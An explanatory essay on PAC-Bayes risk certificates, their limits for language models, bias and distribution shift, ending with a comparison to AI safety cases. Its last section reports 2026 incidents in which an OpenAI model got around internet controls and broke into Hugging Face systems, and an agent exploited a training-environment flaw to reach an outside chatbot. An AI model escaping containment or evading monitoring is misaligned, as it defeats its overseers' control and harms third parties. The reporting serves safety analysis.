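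This network's overall error rate was 21%, which doesn't show that nearly all its mistakes were of the dangerous kind. The certificate makes it easier to see that no clinic should use the network. But a developer can also compute a separate bound for each type of mistake and combine them, which likewise covers every set of costs and is sometimes tighter. Compared with this method, the new bound was tighter on MNIST and looser on the skin images. Across nine artificial cases, it was tighter in four, looser in three and equally tight in two.

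### Bounds for language models

A language model predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, from the text before it. For these models, researchers have mostly used the simplest PAC-Bayes bound, with a weight $P(h)$ for each model. A model that compresses to $C$ bits gets a weight of roughly $2^{-C}$. Leaving out a small term, the allowance for error is then

$$\Delta\sqrt{\frac{C\ln 2+\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}$$

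where $\Delta$ is the range of the loss and $m$ is the number of examples. A model that fits its training data and compresses well relative to the amount of data gets a good guarantee.

In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) computed the first non-vacuous bounds for large language models, using models with up to about 800 million weights. They treated whole documents as the independent examples because tokens in a text depend on one another. They also mixed a little random guessing into the model's predictions to cap the loss, which usually has no upper limit. The bounds cover the average loss per document and the share of next tokens that the model gets wrong. A bound is non-vacuous if it is better than random guessing, which is a low bar because a random guess from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens is wrong 99.998% of the time.

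To compress the models far enough, they had to restrict training so severely that the models produced ungrammatical text. Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, avoided this by counting tokens instead of documents as examples, using a result about sequences in which each step may depend on the earlier ones. For example, LLaMA2-70B, a model from Meta with 70 billion weights, takes up 140 billion bits at 2 bits per weight. With a dataset of 1.2 trillion tokens, the square root in the formula is about 0.2. If the examples were documents of 1,000 tokens each, it would be 6.4, and the bound would be vacuous. The 2024 bounds were non-vacuous for this model, which people actually use.

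In exchange, the 2024 bound covers only the loss on new next tokens after passages that appear in the training data, not the loss on new passages. Lotfi and colleagues defended the use of this quantity by showing that an estimate of it tracked accuracy on other tasks almost perfectly across several sizes of GPT-2. That is encouraging, but the correlation comes from a few related models, and the theorem does not guarantee it.

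Finzi and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, tightened the token-level approach by accounting for how much the loss varies. They found that the guaranteed gap shrinks as models and datasets grow together. The guarantee still applies to the loss in predicting text.

None of these results limits how often a chatbot states a falsehood or helps someone do harm. Web text contains many false statements, and a model lowers its loss by predicting them accurately. The versions of LLaMA that Meta tuned for conversation got worse bounds than the originals, because the tuning made them worse at predicting ordinary text. A test-set bound could address a chatbot's behaviour more directly. If reviewers found no harmful answer among 1,000 randomly chosen conversations, the true rate would be below 0.3% at 95% confidence, provided the reviewers judged correctly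 and later conversations came from the same source.

### Does a bound explain why a network generalises?

Some theorists hoped these bounds would explain why networks that can memorise random labels do so well on real data. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform Convergence May Be Unable to Explain Generalization in Deep Learning*, argued that a large family of bounds, those that hold for every model in some set at once, cannot explain this. They shrank the set as far as they could, to the models that training typically produces, and built examples in which these models had almost no error on new data. For each model, they could still construct a dataset that resembled an ordinary sample but on which the model got nearly everything wrong. A bound that covers both the model and that dataset has to allow a gap of nearly 100% between error on the sample and error on new data. *Explaining generalization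 in deep learning* (2021) extends the analysis to PAC-Bayes bounds converted to apply to a single, non-random network.

Picard-Weibel and colleagues (2025) showed in *How Good Is PAC-Bayes at Explaining Generalisation?* that a PAC-Bayes bound can be good only if $P$ already gives enough weight to models that perform well. The MNIST results above fit this description. Ordinary training on half of the data produced a network with a 1% error, which the theorem could then certify, but the theorem did not explain why that training worked so well.

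Jeffrey Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy replied to Nagarajan and Kolter in 2020. They argued that theorists can apply such bounds to a simpler stand-in for the trained network and then separately bound the difference between the two. Compression bounds also partly explain why networks generalise, because a model that fits a huge dataset while taking up far fewer bits than the data cannot have memorised all of it. Dziugaite and Roy had claimed only to demonstrate some generalisation, not to explain all of it. They suspected that their bounds were too high partly because many different settings of the weights give the same network. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds* (2025) addresses one such case, in which rescaling the weights leaves the network's outputs unchanged.

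The objection matters less for assurance than for science. A hospital can rely on a valid certificate without knowing why its network generalises, just as it can rely on a well-run test. But a certificate that depends on a $P$ learned from the hospital's own data is little help in predicting which network would work at another hospital.

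## What does he say current AI lacks, and what would deployment require?

In an August 2019 interview with Synced, the main technical gap Shawe-Taylor named was the lack of an explanation for deep learning's success. He said theory "needs to catch up" on when and why these systems work so well, and when and why they work less well or are less robust. The failures matter more for deployment, because a hospital that knows in advance which X-rays its model will misread can send those to a radiologist. It can't identify them from an average error rate, even a good one.

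He did not sound alarmed about this. He thought that what researchers learned from kernel methods had "set the scene" for the return of deep networks, and that practice had since moved ahead of theory again, so theory needed more work. His account is generous to kernel methods, on which he wrote two textbooks. Most histories give more of the credit for the return of deep networks to faster processors and larger datasets.

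### The rest of the 2019 interview

He argued for theory partly because of cost. Developers were solving problems by using enormous amounts of computation and data and trying every variant. Big companies can afford this, but researchers in developing countries can't, so he wanted methods that people understand well enough to get right without hundreds of experiments. He was then working with a network of AI researchers in sub-Saharan Africa, with Canadian development funding.

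The argument is attractive, but his own certificates support only half of it. They help a laboratory that is short of data, but they need extra computing time, which is a burden for a laboratory with few machines.

He also objected that much of the data was Western and reflected a Western way of seeing and doing things, which made systems trained on it less useful elsewhere. He proposed collecting data from other cultures that was more relevant to the task. He seems to have remained interested in this theme. In a November 2024 item on the AI-on-Demand platform, a European website for AI research, he talks about making use of Europe's cultural diversity.

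Synced asked Shawe-Taylor whether research could overcome problems such as bias, poor interpretability and inappropriate use. He expected new approaches to come from within machine learning, but said that "solving" was probably too strong a word. He thinks the biases of AI systems reflect our own, which we fail to notice until a machine reproduces them. UNDP's *AI, gender bias and development* similarly says that a more diverse AI industry would be more likely to notice biases. It reports that women are 22% of AI professionals and under 14% of those in senior posts.

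UNDP adds that models sometimes exaggerate the patterns in their data rather than just reflecting them. Simple arithmetic shows one way this can happen. Suppose 70% of the nurses in a training text are women and a model has to guess a nurse's pronoun with nothing else to go on. If it writes "she" 70% of the time, it will be wrong in 42% of cases. If it always writes "she", it will be wrong in only 30%, but its output will include no male nurses. Scale makes this worse. The UK government's *AI Insights* warns that millions of people may use the same biased model, that they tend to question its advice less because it seems authoritative, and that its output can end up in the training data of later models.

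Asked to define human-centred AI, Shawe-Taylor said it should empower people. He disliked the idea of machines making the decisions while humans relax, which he thought would be boring rather than fulfilling. He was not very worried about job losses, provided that displaced workers get more interesting jobs and the training to do them. He said the real question was how quickly that could happen.

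An error rate can't show whether a deployment meets this standard. Two hospitals could buy the same X-ray model with the same certificate. Radiologists at one might use it to find scans that deserve a second look, while those at the other spend all day approving its results. Only the first hospital would meet his standard, but he offered no way to measure the difference.

He also rejected the idea that Europe's data protection law, the GDPR, would hurt innovation. He said it might restrict some businesses but was also driving research into systems that respect privacy. The organisers of a workshop at NeurIPS (2019) gave this some support, writing that the GDPR and similar laws had reinforced the need for their field, federated learning, in which organisations such as hospitals train a shared model without pooling their records.

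### Measuring bias in language models

Five years after the interview, he and 18 co-authors tested his remark about bias in a 2024 report (van Niekerk et al.). They examined three language models: GPT-2 and ChatGPT from OpenAI, and Llama 2 from Meta. They looked at whether the models associated certain words with women or men, whether they wrote about women and men positively or negatively, and how much the text varied with the gender and culture of its subject. These are different kinds of bias, so a model can write politely about women and still show them only in domestic roles.

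The Star's *International Women's Day* (2024), an AFP report, quotes the finding that each model showed "unequivocal evidence of prejudice against women". The models linked women with words such as "home", "family" and "children", and some produced sexist or misogynistic text. According to IRCAI, the researchers also found cultural stereotypes and negative portrayals of gay people. NDTV's *AI Tools By OpenAI, Meta Show Sexist Stereotypes, Says UNESCO* notes that GPT-3.5, the model behind the version of ChatGPT they tested, was less biased than the other two.

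The recommendations are that governments should set frameworks for fairness and accountability, companies should study how their systems affect different groups, developers should collect more equitable data and make their algorithms transparent, and the public should learn about AI bias. The most useful recommendation for Shawe-Taylor's own field is to develop objective, scalable methods of assessing bias.

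Learning theory could help with sexist answers, because a test-set bound applies to them as it does to any other mistake. But reviewers have to decide what counts as sexist, and someone has to decide which prompts to draw from. If the prompts are trick questions written by researchers, the bound applies to trick questions and not to the requests people actually make.

All three models are now obsolete. GPT-2 dates from 2019 and Llama 2 from 2023, so the findings do not give a bias rate for the chatbots of late 2026. A repeat of the same tests on current models is hard to find. *AI is getting women wrong as gender bias persists, data reveals* (Carmo, 2026) reports UN Women's warning that AI still reproduces old stereotypes. UN Women's *AI is already rewriting reality for billions of people* cites a study in which 44% of 133 AI systems showed gender bias. That study did not repeat the 2024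 tests, and its researchers seem to have collected systems already known to be biased. If so, 44% is the share of those biased systems whose bias concerned gender, not the share of all AI systems that show gender bias.

Oxford Internet Institute's *Do language models have an issue with gender?* bears more directly on whether developers can remove such biases. It describes tests on 16 models, including versions of GPT-2, Llama and Mistral. Later training can teach a model not to state a stereotype, but the researchers found that the model's internal representation of gender still relied on it. The models also tended to associate transgender and gender-diverse people with mental illness. These models are old too, but the result fits Shawe-Taylor's doubts about the word "solving". It also means that a model could pass tests of what it writes and still use the stereotype when it ranks job applicants.

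### When a valid certificate is not enough

A model with a correct proof and a tight certificate could still be one that a hospital should not use, for example because its data are biased. Suppose the radiologists who labelled the X-rays overlooked one in five tumours in women. The theorem measures error as disagreement with the labels, so a model that reproduced their labels perfectly would have a true error of zero but would miss every tumour they missed.

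A low average error can also hide a high error in one group of patients. If the certified error is 5% and a group makes up 10% of patients, the certificate alone doesn't rule out a 50% error within that group, since all the mistakes might fall there. For a group that makes up 5%, it doesn't rule out 100%. This is the statistical side of Shawe-Taylor's complaint about Western data. People who are rare in a dataset hardly affect the average, so a developer can certify a low error for a system that doesn't work for them at all.

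Or the hospital may be measuring the wrong thing. It wants to find the patients who most need extra care, but it has no record of need, so it trains a model to predict next year's medical costs. Patients who struggle to get appointments cost less than equally sick patients who don't, so even a model that predicts costs very accurately will rank them as healthier. A tighter bound on the error in predicting costs would not correct this ranking.

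Distribution shift can do damage even if the model treats each kind of patient exactly as before. Take a screening clinic where one patient in 100 has a tumour. The model misses half of the tumours and raises a false alarm for 2.5% of healthy patients, so its error is

$$0.01\times 0.5+0.99\times 0.025\approx 3\%$$

The hospital then moves it to a cancer ward where half of the patients have tumours:

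$$0.5\times 0.5+0.5\times 0.025\approx 26\%$$

The 3% was correct, and it is still correct for the clinic.

Theorists can extend a guarantee to new conditions if they can limit how different those conditions are. For any loss between 0 and 1,

$$R_{\text{new}}(h)\le R_{\text{old}}(h)+d$$

where $d$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two sources give to any one event. Here the share of patients with tumours has risen from 1% to 50%, so $d$ is at least 0.49 and the limit is at least 52%. That is true but not much use. To get a smaller $d$, or a better measure of the difference, the hospital would need data from the ward, and if it has enough labelled scans from there it might as well test the model on them. Researchers were well aware of the problem in 2019, when NeurIPS's *Safety and Robustness in Decision Making* (2019), a workshop, took up safe performance when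 the environment changes or the model's assumptions are wrong.

### Guarantees other than accuracy

The abstract for another workshop at the same conference, NeurIPS's *Machine Learning with Guarantees*, has a longer list of questions: how accurate a model will be, whether its predictions will be fair, whether it will reveal information about individuals, and whether it is vulnerable to attack. It cites Shawe-Taylor's first book with Cristianini as a classic example of designing an algorithm around a bound. But the abstract lists no authors, so it is better evidence of what the field wanted than of his opinions.

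Each item on the list needs its own mathematics. For privacy, the usual definition is differential privacy, which limits how much one person's record can affect the result of training. If $A$ is the training algorithm and $D$ and $D'$ are two datasets that differ in one patient's record, then for every set $S$ of possible results,

$$\Pr[A(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D')\in S]$$

With $\varepsilon=0.1$, adding a patient's record can make any result at most about 11% more likely, so someone who sees the trained model learns very little about whether the patient's record was in the data. This holds even if the model is useless at finding tumours. Similarly, a guarantee against attacks might establish that no change to an X-ray below a certain size can alter the model's verdict, but the verdict could still be wrong.

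The guarantees can also conflict. Developers usually achieve differential privacy by adding random noise during training, which tends to raise the error rate, often by more for small groups. A hospital that wanted all four guarantees would have to decide how much accuracy to give up for privacy, and for which patients, because that choice can't be derived from a theorem.

### Two meanings of transparency

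"Transparency" can mean knowing why a method works or being able to explain a decision to the person it affects. Shawe-Taylor mostly addresses the first. When he asked for a better understanding of deep learning, he meant a theory of when such systems succeed and fail. The workshop abstract refers to a similar kind of understanding when it says that bounds help explain "black-box" systems.

A patient whose scan the model has cleared wants to know which features of her image led to that result and whether a doctor could dispute it. A certificate doesn't tell her this, because it covers an average over many patients and not her image in particular. Even a complete theory of deep learning might not help her, just as a good theory of why juries are usually right would not explain one verdict. Conversely, all the decisions made by a short list of rules can be explained, even if 30% of them are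 wrong.

In the interview, Shawe-Taylor mentioned "explainable" systems only when describing European research interests. He also spoke of work that combines learning from data with logical reasoning, which might make individual decisions easier to follow. When Synced asked about both bias and interpretability, he answered about bias. He has worked on documents that go further, as UNESCO's Recommendation includes explainability and the 2024 report recommends transparent algorithms. But his mathematics doesn't provide explanations for individuals, and he has not claimed that it does.

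### Comparison with safety cases

Aviation and nuclear engineers write a safety case rather than rely on a single number. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. AI companies have begun to borrow the idea. Shawe-Taylor does not seem to have commented on their efforts, but comparing safety cases with his certificates helps show what the certificates leave out.

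According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), a safety case has objectives, arguments that the system meets them, evidence for those arguments, and a scope within which they hold. A risk certificate has all four on a smaller scale. The right-hand column of the table outlines what a safety case for training an AI agent might contain.

| Component | Risk certificate for an X-ray model | Safety case for training an AI agent |
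|---|---|---|
| Objective | error below 5% | no serious harm during training |
| Argument | a theorem | several safeguards would prevent or limit harm |
| Evidence | mistakes on labelled images | attempts to break the safeguards, monitoring records |
| Scope | new images from the same source | this model, in this computing environment |

The certificate is a much stronger argument, because anyone who accepts the assumptions and the data must accept its conclusion at the stated confidence. The safety case has a far more useful objective, but reasonable people can disagree about whether the same evidence is enough. OpenAI acknowledged this in September 2026 in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, where it called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because each new level of capability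 brings new complexity.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, covers research, internal use and public release. According to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a model must pass a safety review before each move to the next stage, and OpenAI may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence falls short. The review covers the safeguards as well as the model. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolating and monitoring the model, because it does not think training a model to behave well is reliable enough alone.

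Its recent accidents show why a bound on the error rate would not have been enough. In July 2026, an OpenAI model got around controls meant to keep it off the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On September 20, an agent working on a search task used a flaw in how the training environment handled internet addresses to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but the job ran for another two and a half hours before staff stopped it. To bound the rate of either failure beforehand, someone would have had to think of it, define it as an error and count how often it happened in representative trials.

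Testers would also need about three million independent trials without a failure to show with 95% confidence that an agent does something dangerous in fewer than one action in a million. OpenAI has used 10,000 agents together on one mathematical problem. If each took 1,000 actions, a rate of one in a million would still mean about ten dangerous actions.

Layering safeguards is one way to address this. If two barriers each fail once in 1,000 attempts, and fail independently, both fail only once in a million. But the assumption of independence is as fragile here as it is in a generalisation bound. In the July breach, a weakness in one internal service for software packages undermined two barriers. The model used the service both to pass messages between agents that should have been isolated from each other and to reach the internet. After the September incident, OpenAI added blocks in two layers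 that it describes as independent, though engineers are better placed than statisticians to judge whether they are.

It also matters who checks the argument. An outsider can recompute a risk certificate if given the model, the data and a record of how the developers chose $P$. A safety case requires judgement, and at OpenAI the company's own staff make most of the judgements, overseen by a committee of its foundation's board, with outside testing for the most capable models. The Future of Life Institute's *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report* (2019) summarises a more independent arrangement proposed by Clark and Hadfield, in which developers would have to buy regulatory services from private firms that the government oversees.

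A certificate could still be one piece of evidence in a safety case. OpenAI replays records of its staff's programming sessions to see how a new model behaves, and a bound could give an upper limit on how often the model misbehaves in similar sessions. A certificate would be less useful for the filters that block requests for help with cyberattacks. People who want that help will keep rewording their requests until one gets through, so later requests will not come from the same distribution as those in the test.
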